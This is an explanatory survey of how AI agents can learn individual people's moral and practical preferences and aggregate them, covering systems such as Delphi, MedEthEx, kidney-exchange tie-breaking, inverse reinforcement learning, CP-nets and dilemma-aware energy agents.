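# How AI agents can learn people's preferences and combine them fairly

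## What does it mean to build an ethical agent from people's preferences?

Machine ethics is a field of computer science and philosophy that tries to make machines behave ethically toward people. It studies the conduct of the machine itself, whereas computer ethics studies how people ought to use computers. An artificial agent is any program or robot that chooses among actions, such as a car steering through an unavoidable crash, a program matching kidney donors with patients, or a chatbot answering a question. Some researchers try to write ethical rules into such agents, while others want the agent to find out what the people it affects would prefer and act on a fair combination of their preferences.

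Machine ethics and value alignment have much the same goal. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish them by method. Machine ethics gives an agent explicit moral reasoning, while value alignment shapes its behaviour indirectly, often through training on human feedback. The two fields overlap, and both include work on preferences.

### Rules, examples, or both

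*Artificial morality* (2005), by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, sorted the ways of giving ethics to a machine into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches, and these labels are still used. According to the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a top-down designer assumes that people already know enough about right and wrong and need only translate that knowledge into a program. A bottom-up designer assumes that a machine can learn how to act from enough correctly labelled examples. A hybrid approach combines the two.

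*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a very simple top-down system that implements hedonistic act utilitarianism. This is Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action is the one likely to bring the most net pleasure, counting everyone equally. The user enters each possible action, the people it would affect, and a rough estimate of how pleasant the result would be for each person and how likely. The program converts pleasure to a number between 2 and −2 and likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two for each person, and adds up the products. For example, an action that is somewhat likely to please one person very much and very likely to displease another a little scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. The calculation is simple, but the theory can justify killing one person to save five, and Anderson and colleagues moved on from it for reasons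 of this kind.

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took a bottom-up approach. They trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations, most of them from crowdworkers in the United States. On examples held out of training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues chose this method partly because it leaves less room for the researchers' own moral commitments. But the crowdworkers' commitments still shape Delphi's judgements. These workers were mostly educated and white, and the team found that Delphi had pervasive biases and little awareness of other cultures.

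MedEthEx, also by Anderson and colleagues, is a hybrid. It deals only with the dilemma of whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The designers supplied three duties from medical ethics: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. They scored how far each action satisfies or violates each duty on a scale from −2 to +2, which gave 18 possible cases. A learning program then worked out how the duties weigh against one another. It derived a principle from ethicists' verdicts on four cases, and that principle covered the other 14. In one of the four, a patient with long-standing religious objections refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, and the verdict is to accept his decision because it is fully his own. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the program can learn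 a principle only where the experts agree.

### Why disagreement led researchers to preferences

People, including experts, often disagree about ethics. A designer who programs a utilitarian car chooses a moral theory for every passenger and pedestrian, many of whom would have chosen differently. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), some researchers try to infer what people value from their behaviour or feedback because suitable moral goals are so hard to identify and encode. In *Ethical Alignment in Citizen-Centric AI*, Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues give the example of a home energy system. A utilitarian might want it to optimise consumption for the whole building, someone who sees being eco-friendly as a virtue might want it to use up renewable power first, and a third person might want it to follow fixed rules about weather, comfort and cost. Deshmukh and colleagues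 conclude that the system should find out which outlook its user holds instead of imposing one on everybody.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, describes three ways to handle moral disagreement, not all of which rely on preferences. A moral solution applies an ethical theory, or principles that people could agree on, and largely ignores who believes what. An epistemic solution treats people's opinions as evidence about what is right. A compromise solution feeds their opinions into a fair procedure, such as a vote. Robinson finds that AI researchers favour compromise, probably in part because they tend to treat moral disagreement as a conflict between preferences.

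Anyone who builds an agent from people's preferences assumes that a fair procedure is the right response even to moral disagreements. Two of Robinson's examples show why that is contestable. Carla wants to spend a holiday skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. There is no fact about which is better, so all they can do is find a fair arrangement. Emma and Fred would both like to keep travelling, but they disagree about whether they are obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and each thinks the other is mistaken. If there is a truth about what they owe, a compromise may get it wrong.

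Basing an agent's ethics on people's preferences has practical advantages. People who reject the ethics of a driverless car may refuse to ride in one, however well philosophers defend it. A vote also offers some protection against a theory's extreme implications. For example, a powerful agent following total utilitarianism might try to maximize the world's population, a plan few people would vote for. Robinson points out that epistemic solutions, which treat everybody's views as evidence, may share both advantages. The case for preferences is therefore good when the alternative is a theory that one designer picks alone, but much weaker when the alternative is an epistemic solution.

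### Preference, utility and social choice

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether the person states it or an observer infers it from choices. A utility is a number that measures how good an option is for one person, or how good that person considers it. The difference matters when two people want different things. Suppose Carla prefers skiing to snorkelling and Dan prefers the reverse. Their rankings alone give a tie. But if Carla rates skiing 9 and snorkelling 8, while Dan rates them 2 and 9, snorkelling wins by 17 to 11. Adding the numbers makes sense only if a point on Carla's scale is worth the same as a point on Dan's, and nobody can check that directly.

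The most common way to collect preferences in this field is the pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two options and picks the better one. With enough answers, a researcher can fit a preference model, which is a formula or trained network that predicts which option a person would choose. Aggregation means combining several people's preferences, or several values, into one ranking or decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules for turning individual preferences into a collective decision, and voting rules are its most familiar subject.

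### Two position papers

*Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) starts from the weaknesses of the main schools of moral philosophy. Rules about duties are easy to implement but rigid. Weighing consequences takes complicated calculations that may go wrong. Virtue is opaque and needs long training toward a goal that no one can specify. Even the rule "don't lie" is little use to a machine that cannot tell which of its messages would be lies. In 2016, recognizing lies seemed as if it might require something like general intelligence. Language models such as Delphi, which take in a situation described in plain words, have since removed part of the difficulty.

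Greene and colleagues proposed using two existing tools from AI research. Hard constraints rule options out entirely, so a plan in which somebody gets killed is never considered. Preferences, or soft constraints, rank the remaining options by degree. When several people and machines decide together, each ranks the options and a voting rule picks the winner. The paper's main warning is that a group that aggregates only preferences may choose something that no ethical principle would allow. It proposes instead a "fusion" of preferences, values and ethical principles, in which preferences cannot override the principles.

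The paper is vague about how such a fusion would work, and asks whether ethical principles could enter the vote as the preferences of a dummy participant. Rossi is a little more definite in the slides *Moral Preferences*, and suggests merging a moral ranking with an ordinary one and giving the moral ranking priority, so that preferences decide only where ethics permits. For example, a butler robot that finds the fridge empty could consult the family's tastes when choosing what to cook, but only among ethically acceptable options, which would rule out cooking the cat.

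Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, considered two general methods. One was to extend game theory, the mathematics of decisions among parties with different interests. In the trust game, a player receives $100 and can give back any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and passes it to a second player, who may return some. If both players care only about money, the second returns nothing and the first, foreseeing this, gives nothing. Real players do give, and Conitzer and colleagues suspect that many feel it would be wrong to betray someone who has trusted them. Standard game theory leaves out such reasons, so the paper calls for new solution concepts that include them.

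Their other method was machine learning. Researchers would describe dilemmas by their morally relevant features, ask people to judge them, and train a program on the judgements. Under their approach, a moral AI need not "dictate one true answer" when people disagree. It may be enough to learn how much different people care about each feature. The designer could then adopt the values of one person or group, keep only the values that everyone shares, or use models of many people's values to cast votes on the options. Noothigattu and colleagues turned this last idea into a working proposal in 2018.

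This approach has people vote on moral judgements themselves, whereas Greene and colleagues wanted principles to take precedence over the vote. Another objection is that a machine taught by people will never be better than people. Conitzer and colleagues replied that aggregation can cancel out the moral mistakes peculiar to individuals. That is true when people err in different directions, but a prejudice that most voters share will remain in the result, as Delphi's biases illustrate.

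### From a question to an action

Building an agent this way takes five steps. The designers elicit preferences, which means getting people to reveal them. They learn a preference model from each person's answers. They show what the model has learned to that person, who can then inspect and correct it. They combine the models, or the preferences themselves, by some rule. The agent then acts on the result.

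Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, applied most of this sequence to a real problem. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use ordinary people's judgements only to break these ties, so that no preference could reduce the number of transplants.

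They first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should and should not count. Age, health-related behaviour and general health ranked highest. The team turned these into three attributes with two values each: 30 or 70 years old, rare or frequent drinking before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. That makes eight fictional patients and 28 possible pairs, and another 289 people chose who should get the kidney in every pair. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank was chosen 94.0% of the time. A 70-year-old who was otherwise the same was chosen 56.1% of the time, compared with 43.5% for a 30-year-old who drank frequently and had skin cancer in remission. The team used the answers to estimate one weight per profile for the whole group, so learning and combining preferences happened together. They then built the weights into the algorithm.

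In simulations, the exact weights hardly mattered beyond the order in which they ranked patients. Prioritizing patients did make a difference, mainly for pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. Their chances of a match rose or fell significantly with their weight. Freedman and colleagues offered the study as a proof of concept. For real use, they would want doctors, policy-makers and exchange participants to help set the weights. These people are stakeholders, meaning that they are affected by the agent's decisions or responsible for them.

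### What gets combined: values, uncertainties, people

In the kidney study, "combining" meant pooling people's answers. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish two other things an agent may have to combine, and they work through a single case to show it. A content-moderation agent must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, the picture of a naked child, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, that documents the horrors of the Vietnam War. The post belongs to a news article on the dangers of chemical weapons. The hour of posting and the author's name are morally irrelevant. Three other facts count for or against each option:

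| | Shows a naked child | Is in the public domain | Is a historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | + | neutral | − |
| Leave it up | − | + | + |

Value aggregation combines considerations like these into one verdict on each option. If the agent counts plus signs, leaving the post up wins by two to one. If it judges each option by its most decisive factor, both may come out negative. A rule that requires at least two plus signs permits only leaving the post up, and a rule that rejects any option with a minus sign permits neither. The facts are the same in each case, so the designer's choice of rule determines the verdict before anyone consults the users.

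Uncertainty aggregation becomes necessary when the agent does not know which situation it is in, or which moral view to apply. Baum and Slavkovik borrow the form of expected utility, the standard formula for decisions under risk:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

Here a is an option, c a possible context, v a way of scoring options that expresses some moral view, and Pr(c, v) the probability that the agent assigns to that context and view together. In an invented example with only one moral view, the audience is either adults or children. Leaving the post up scores 2 for adults and −3 for children, while removing it scores −1 and 2. If there is a 30% chance that the audience is children, leaving the post up has an expected score of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 and removing it has −0.1, so the agent leaves it up. Removing it scores higher once the chance of a young audience passes 37.5%. The same sum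 can include rival moral views, but it is much harder to say where their probabilities should come from.

In social aggregation, each stakeholder ranks the options, and a rule combines the rankings into a collective choice. The requirement that an option everybody ranks first should win is easy to defend. There is no standard list of further conditions, and some attractive ones conflict. A parent, a historian and a news editor might rank removal and non-removal differently, and each will have weighed the child's dignity against the historical record by a rule that the agent never sees. Because the agent doesn't need that rule, the method is attractive when people cannot agree on the weighing, but this is also why Baum and Slavkovik deny that it can replace moral reasoning.

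## How does an agent learn one person's preferences?

An agent cannot ask a person about every choice it will face, so it has to build its preference model from a limited number of answers or observed actions.

### From answers to weights

Most researchers start from a random utility model. The model represents each option as a feature vector, which is a list of numbers describing it, such as a patient's age and number of dependents. Each feature has a weight, and the weighted features add up to the option's utility for that person:

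U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

People do not always choose the option with the higher utility. They get distracted, misread the question or waver between close options, and they may answer the same question differently on another day. The model therefore adds a random amount, called noise, to each utility and predicts that the person will pick the option with the higher total. The wider the gap between the utilities, the less often noise changes which option the person picks.

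The exact probability depends on the kind of noise. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses this formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, note that the formula follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model assumes Gaussian noise, which follows the ordinary symmetrical bell curve, and its probability is the area under such a curve up to the utility gap. Both models give 50% when the utilities are equal and approach certainty as the gap grows.

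Suppose a person choosing who should receive a kidney gives a weight of 0.8 to each dependent and −0.05 to each year of age. One dependent then counts as much as being 16 years younger. A 40-year-old with two dependents scores 2 × 0.8 − 40 × 0.05 = −0.4, and a childless 30-year-old scores −30 × 0.05 = −1.5. Only the gap of 1.1 enters the formula, so it doesn't matter that both scores are negative. Bradley–Terry predicts that the person will choose the 40-year-old with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.1), or about 0.75. Thurstone–Mosteller, with noise of the same spread, gives about 0.73. Doubling both weights would leave the ranking of patients unchanged but raise the Bradley–Terry probability to 0.90, so the overall size of the weights reflects how consistently the person chooses.

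The agent does not know the weights at first. It starts with a guess and corrects it after each answer. A standard correction adds this amount to each weight:

step size × (actual choice − predicted probability) × (difference in that feature)

The actual choice is 1 if the person picked the first option and 0 if they picked the second. Measuring age in decades makes the two features vary by similar amounts, and the age weight becomes −0.5 per decade. The patients differ by two dependents and one decade. Suppose the person chooses the 30-year-old, against the prediction. The prediction was too high by 0.75, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight on dependents falls from 0.8 to 0.65 and the weight on age goes from −0.5 to −0.575. The model now gives the 40-year-old a probability of 0.67. If the person had chosen the 40-year-old, the error would have been 0.25 and both weights would have moved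 a third as far, in the opposite direction.

The agent cannot tell from one answer whether this person cares less about dependents than it thought or more about youth, so the rule changes both weights. The choice of question matters because asking about two patients who differ only in age would help the agent separate these two possibilities.

### When people don't add things up

A weighted sum of patients' features predicts well which of two patients a person would give a kidney to. Cousins and colleagues used data from two studies in which 55 people each judged several hundred pairs of patients over ten days. The patients differed in features such as dependents, years of life gained and drinking. They fitted a separate model to each participant on 70% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. Weighted sums correctly predicted 90% of the answers in the first study and 89% in the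 second.

But people may reach these answers in a different way. In earlier interviews, some participants said they cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others counted how many features favoured each patient. Cousins and colleagues therefore built a two-stage model. It first learns a separate curve for each feature, which can be a straight line, a threshold or something in between. One feature can also change how another counts. The model then adds up the results and compares the patients. The ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

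For one participant, the two-stage model gave far more weight to a patient's first dependent than to a second, and it counted years of life gained only when a patient had no dependents. It predicted 78% of this person's answers, compared with 76% for a weighted sum, which captured neither pattern.

Across all participants, the new model reached 90% in both studies, a gain of at most one percentage point. The gain was larger on simulated people, with 89% against 85%, but the researchers had programmed these to use the kinds of shortcut that the model can represent. A weighted sum is therefore hard to beat on prediction alone. The better argument for the two-stage model is that a person could check whether the learned curves are right. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand or trust the curves.

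The weights matter even when everyone agrees on which way each attribute should count. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 28 choices about which patient should get a kidney, using the design that Freedman and colleagues had used with people. When patients differed in a single attribute, the models almost always chose the same patient as the human majority. They departed from the majority when attributes favored different patients, which suggests that they weigh the attributes differently than people do.

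### Learning from behaviour

An agent can also learn by watching what a person does. Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The utility of a course of action, or trajectory, is the sum of the rewards along it.

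In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and the agent works out how to collect as much as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from a person's behaviour and looks for rewards that would make this behaviour the best, or nearly the best, thing to do.

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A commuter who always takes the train evidently prefers it to the bus and the car, but we can't tell from her trips whether she would take the bus or the car if the trains stopped. Maximum-entropy IRL, a common version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), assumes that people are more likely to take actions that lead to higher total reward, but otherwise choose at random. It adjusts the rewards until a simulated person takes each action in each state as often as the real person does.

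Laidlaw and Russell (2021) point out in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that nearly all IRL methods assume people act optimally or make only random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, and an observer cannot easily tell a bad attempt at one goal from a good attempt at another. For example, a driver who takes a slow road every day because he doesn't know about the fast one looks just like a driver who takes it for the scenery. Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that people demonstrating a task for a robot often perform it badly because the robot is hard to control.

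Laidlaw and Russell found that decisions made under uncertainty reveal more about a person's preferences than clear-cut ones. A doctor who treats patients for a heart attack whenever its probability is at least 20% must consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as needless treatment, because at exactly 20% needless treatment is four times as likely. If tests were always conclusive, all doctors would treat the same patients, and an observer would learn nothing about this trade-off. Laidlaw and Russell proved that an observer can sometimes work out the trade-off exactly, even when the doctor ignores part of the evidence. Their proofs cover one-off yes-or-no decisions and assume that the observer and the doctor both know how likely each diagnosis is, given the evidence. If the doctor overestimates the risk of a heart attack, the observer will overestimate how bad the doctor considers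 a missed one.

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead watches two trajectories, such as two recorded drives, and says which is better. The agent applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the total rewards of the two drives and corrects its estimates much as in the kidney example. Developers of language models use a similar method on comparisons from many people at once.

People can judge a drive without being able to drive well, and Bıyık considers comparisons more reliable than demonstrations. Comparisons can also cover mediocre behaviour that a skilled driver would never show. But a demonstration contains a choice at every moment, while a comparison gives one answer about the whole trajectory, so the agent may need many comparisons. The usual model still treats mistakes as random and expects more of them when two options are almost equally good. So if a person consistently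 overlooks cyclists at the edge of the video, the agent will learn that cyclists don't matter.

### Learning what values mean and how a person weighs them

A reward function may predict a person's behaviour without giving any information about their moral values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first learns what each value means in a particular setting, called its grounding, and then learns how much weight a person gives each value, called their value system.

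In their running example, a driver cares about efficiency twice as much as sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, because the traffic wastes fuel. A highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway even though it is slower. A weight makes sense only together with the scale of its value, because the same weights could give the city route the higher total if fuel use were measured on another scale.

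The method learns the groundings from pairs of trajectories, each labelled with how much better one trajectory is than the other on a single value. The agent needs the size of the difference, not just a ranking, because it will later have to trade a loss on one value against a gain on another. A neural network learns a separate reward function for each value from these comparisons. The method then keeps the reward functions fixed and uses maximum-entropy IRL to find the weights on the values that best reproduce a person's behaviour. The method assumes that everyone understands the values in roughly the same way, and that people decide by a weighted sum of values and consider other things only to break ties.

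Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent responds to a fire in a high-rise building and balances professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives no matter what). Evacuating people from an intense fire serves proximity but may violate professionalism, because it endangers the firefighter. In Roadworld, drivers travel through a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai and weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

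| | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated comparisons | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned groundings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Pairs ranked correctly with learned groundings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

The learned weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones in Firefighters, but were sometimes far off in Roadworld. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, but the method learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These weights still ranked 95% of the test pairs correctly and led to the same choice of routes, because fast roads in this network also save fuel. An observer therefore can't tell from the routes whether a driver is in a hurry or cares about the environment. An agent that showed its user these weights would misrepresent the user's values, and its predictions could be wrong in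 a city where the fast roads use more fuel.

No people took part in these tests. The program computed the comparisons from the true rewards, so they contained no human error. The second step used each simulated agent's complete policy (its rule for acting in every state), whereas a real observer would see only some of a person's trips. The results therefore show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would work on people.

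The same group had already tried a related method on real, one-off choices. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) used data from 388 travellers in Switzerland, who each made nine choices between two train routes. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. A single set of weights for all travellers matched an average of 80.7% of each traveller's choices, and dividing them into three groups raised this to 84.5%.

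The single set put practically all its weight on comfort. The researchers had defined a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of cases, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, so they left the comfort ranking to the model. They suspect that the model ranked these routes to fit the travellers' choices. If so, the high weight on comfort partly reflects a gap in the definition and doesn't show that Swiss travellers care about little else.

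A preference model can also predict a person's choices well and still be a poor basis for training an agent. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 firefighters with different value systems. A model trained on a fixed set of comparisons matched 91.5% of their preferences on new pairs, but an agent trained on its rewards behaved incompetently. The fixed comparisons had not trained the model to judge the situations that the agent got into. When the researchers also collected comparisons of the agent's behaviour during training, the model matched 96.8% of preferences and the agent performed nearly as well as one trained on the true rewards.

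### Conditional preferences and hard limits

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one feature can make up for any loss on another. Suppose a designer tries to stop the kidney program from choosing patients who have not consented to a transplant by subtracting 3 from their scores. Each dependent adds 0.8 to a patient's score, so four dependents add 3.2 and outweigh the penalty. A larger penalty only raises the number of dependents needed to outweigh it.

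In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) propose logical models for ethical requirements. Like Greene and colleagues, they would use hard constraints, which they consider ideal for duty-based ethics. Duty-based ethics sorts actions into permissible, impermissible and obligatory. An action with a forbidden combination of features is impermissible no matter how much good it would do. An action that satisfies all the constraints is permissible, and it is obligatory if it is the only one that does.

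Loreggia and colleagues suggest using conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, where ethics calls for a ranking. A CP-net consists of statements such as "if the meal is meat, I prefer red wine to white", each of which applies when everything else is equal. Suppose a diner also prefers meat to fish, and white wine to red with fish. The best meal is then meat with red wine. Changing one item at a time for the worse gives meat with white wine, then fish with white wine, and finally fish with red wine. The three statements therefore rank all four meals without numbers. A weighted sum with one weight for meat and one for red wine could not produce this ranking, because the diner prefers red wine with meat but not with fish.

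A CP-net only ranks options, so a strict prohibition still needs a hard constraint. Loreggia and colleagues prefer CP-nets to a program trained on examples of dilemmas, mainly because such a program may be unable to explain why it judged one action more ethical than another and may pick up biases from its examples. CP-nets also suit moral views that are hard to express in numbers, and they can represent judgements that depend on context, as people's judgements of dilemmas often do.

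The logical models also have drawbacks. If the conditions in a CP-net don't form a loop, an agent can find the best option quickly by going through the features in order. But working out which of two options is better can take a great deal of computation, which is a serious problem in an emergency where both options are bad. CP-nets also cannot represent every possible ranking, and learning them from a person's answers is computationally difficult.

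A learned preference model can rank the options that hard constraints allow, as in Greene and colleagues' proposal, but someone still has to write the constraints. Kant's tests of right action, for example, are not written as a list of forbidden combinations. Loreggia and colleagues suggest writing separate sets of constraints for particular domains.

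## How should an agent ask people about moral conflicts?

An agent that has learned how much weight a person gives each value can settle any conflict between those values by arithmetic, and the person may never know about the conflict. The computer scientist Rémy Chaput wanted agents to notice such conflicts and let their users decide. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of Chaput's doctoral thesis, describes agents that manage buildings' energy use in a simulated smart grid, a local network whose members share electricity.

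Eleven numbers describe each situation, including the hour, the charge of the building's battery and the energy available in the local grid. Six numbers describe an action, such as how much energy to take from the battery, the local grid or the national grid. Chaput chose four values: well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. A separate set of rules rates each action by each value. The agent learns from these ratings how well an action is likely to serve each value in the long run.

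### Why a single score hides the conflict

Chaput gives an example with two values and three actions, which score [0.5, 0.5], [1, 0] and [0, 1]. An agent that stores only the average gives all three a score of 0.5 and has no basis for choosing between them. The separate scores show that the first action is a compromise and that each of the others completely sacrifices one value. Using the lower score instead of the average hides other differences. For example, [0.2, 0.2] and [0.2, 0.8] both get 0.2, although the second is equally good on one value and much better on the other.

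Weights would break the tie. If the user gives the first value 60% and the second 40%, the compromise scores 0.5 and the other two actions score 0.6 and 0.4. But the compromise scores 0.5 whatever the weights are, and one of the other actions always scores at least as much, so a user who wants balance can't reliably get it by adjusting the weights. Chaput also doubts that ordinary users can predict how an agent will behave with given weights. Users' priorities may also depend on the situation. For example, someone who can't stand the cold may put well-being ahead of ecology only in winter.

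### When the agent asks

The agent needs reliable scores before it can tell whether actions conflict. An action that scored [1, 0.3] on its only trial seems to conflict with a well-tested action at [0.8, 0.7]. If its true score is [0.75, 0.3], it is worse on both values and there is nothing to ask the user. Chaput therefore begins with a training phase that tries all the actions in a situation about equally often. Five learners search for good actions in parallel. One weights the four values equally, and each of the others gives 90% of the weight to a single value. The agent uses these weights only to guide the search, not to make later decisions.

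After training, the agent computes the Pareto front. An action is on the front if no other action scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. All three actions in Chaput's example are on the front. An action scoring [0.4, 0.4] would not be, because the compromise scores higher on both values.

Chaput first adapted Bonnemains's definition of a dilemma as a situation in which every possible decision is unsatisfactory. Chaput counted an action as unsatisfactory if another action scored higher on at least one value. This makes every situation with more than one action on the Pareto front a dilemma, and in the first experiments every situation had more than one. A trivial advantage is enough to keep a poor action on the front. For example, [0.900001, 0, 0, 0] stays on the front with [0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9]. The training phase is also designed to find actions that excel on different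 values. And with more values, one action is less likely to be at least as good as another on all of them.

The final definition depends on the user, who sets a threshold for each value. An action is acceptable if it reaches every threshold, and a situation is a dilemma if no action on the front is acceptable. Each threshold is a percentage of the score an action would have if it had earned the highest possible reward every time. Users need percentages because raw scores grow with training. A score of 6 is good if the maximum is 7 (86%) but mediocre if the maximum is 11 (55%).

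Suppose the scores in the three-action example are percentages of this kind. With both thresholds at 40%, the compromise is acceptable and the agent takes it without asking, but with both at 60%, no action passes and the agent asks. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023), a shorter version of the work, also lets users state alternatives. A user might accept either 60% on both ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being.

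The thresholds let users control how often the agent interrupts them, but some conflicts stay hidden. When several actions are acceptable, the agent takes the one with the highest total, which again reduces the user's values to a single score. The agent may also miss a threshold because it is poorly trained rather than because the values conflict. Chaput and colleagues tried 20 random sets of weights on the trained actions, and all scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on environmental sustainability. A user with high environmental standards might face constant questions that a better-trained agent would not ask. Chaput still thinks it safer to set the thresholds too high than too low, because needless questions are only a burden, whereas low thresholds let the agent settle conflicts against the user's wishes.

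### How far one answer reaches

An agent that asked about every dilemma would save its user no work, so it has to reuse answers in similar situations. A choice about energy use at 2:00 a.m. probably still applies at 2:01, but perhaps not at 7:00.

Chaput first tried to group dilemmas automatically. Each of the five learners had sorted situations into as many as 144 types, and two dilemmas went into the same group only if every learner had assigned both to the same type. This rule guaranteed that the same actions would be available in both dilemmas, but it produced 1,826 groups in a simulation of 10,000 steps. The user would have had to answer a question for each group, and more than half of the groups contained only one dilemma.

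A clustering algorithm, which groups situations by how close their numbers are, also created far too many groups. Chaput suspects that the dilemmas arrived in such a scattered order that nearly every one looked new. Numerical closeness may also be a poor way to group situations. A difference of one minute rarely matters, but a user might care a lot whether comfort is at 50% or 49%.

In the final design, users set the boundaries themselves. The agent shows the user the situation and charts of the available actions. The user picks an action and sets a lower and an upper limit for each of the eleven numbers, for example limiting the hour to before 6 a.m. If a later dilemma falls within all the limits, the agent repeats the chosen action. To keep the list of actions short, the agent drops actions whose six numbers are all within 3% of another action's. In the 2023 experiment, an average of 16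 of the 45 candidate actions were on the Pareto front, and four were left after this step.

The agent asked 42 questions in 10,000 steps, most of them in the first 50. The second answer covered about 400 dilemmas and the third about 800. This suggests that the method can spare users a lot of work, but it was tested with only one user, Chaput, and one agent. A newcomer may not know how to draw limits that cover many situations, as a designer does. Wide limits also reduce the number of questions even when the answer doesn't suit every situation inside them, and nobody checked the thousands of choices that the agent made alone.

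All 10,000 steps counted as dilemmas because Chaput had set thresholds that no available action could meet. Chaput regards this as a worst case for the number of questions, but it also means the experiment did not test whether the agent can tell dilemmas from easy decisions. The chapter also describes three scripted users, including a "flexible ecologist" who favours sustainability as long as comfort stays above a minimum, but reports no results for them.

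In the thesis's final chapter, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, Chaput calls the system a proof of concept and acknowledges that the designers alone chose the values and the rules for judging them. Users could therefore decide how much equity to give up, but they had no say in what counted as equity.

### Choosing the question that teaches most

Chaput's agent asks when it has no acceptable action. An agent can also ask in advance and choose each question based on how much it is likely to learn from the answer. Researchers call this active learning.

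Suppose an agent wants to know how many years of age one dependent is worth to a person who is allocating kidneys, and it considers 5, 10, 20 and 40 years equally likely. It could ask the person to choose between a patient with one dependent and a childless patient who is 15 years younger. The person should choose the patient with the dependent if the value is 20 or 40 years, and the younger patient if it is 5 or 10, so a reliable answer would rule out half of the possibilities. If the childless patient were only two years younger, the person should choose the patient with the dependent at all four values, and the agent would learn almost nothing from the answer.

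Real answers are noisy, so the agent calculates an expected information gain for each question:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known

If the person's choices follow their weights 90% of the time, the 15-year question has a gain of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The two-year question has a gain of zero. Subtracting the second term keeps the agent from asking about options the person finds equally good, where the answer is uncertain but would reveal little.

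*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as the standard criterion in preference learning. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies it to robots, using a model of which features people will pay attention to when answering a particular question.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), warn that active learning relies on three assumptions that may fail for moral questions: people's preferences stay the same during the questioning, the agent uses the right kind of model, and answers contain little noise. The team simulated people who violated these assumptions and compared active learning with random questions, asking each simulated person up to 50 questions. The table gives the results for the version based on information gain.

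| Simulated person | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changes preferences; 5 features | Falls back, then usually does better within 10 to 20 questions |
| Changes preferences after 20 or 30 questions; 10 features | Often the same or worse |
| Follows if–then rules, while the agent's model adds up features | Similar or worse with few features, slightly better with many |
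| Lets a few features affect how others count | Better |
| Makes random errors when comparing two options | Better, even with large errors |
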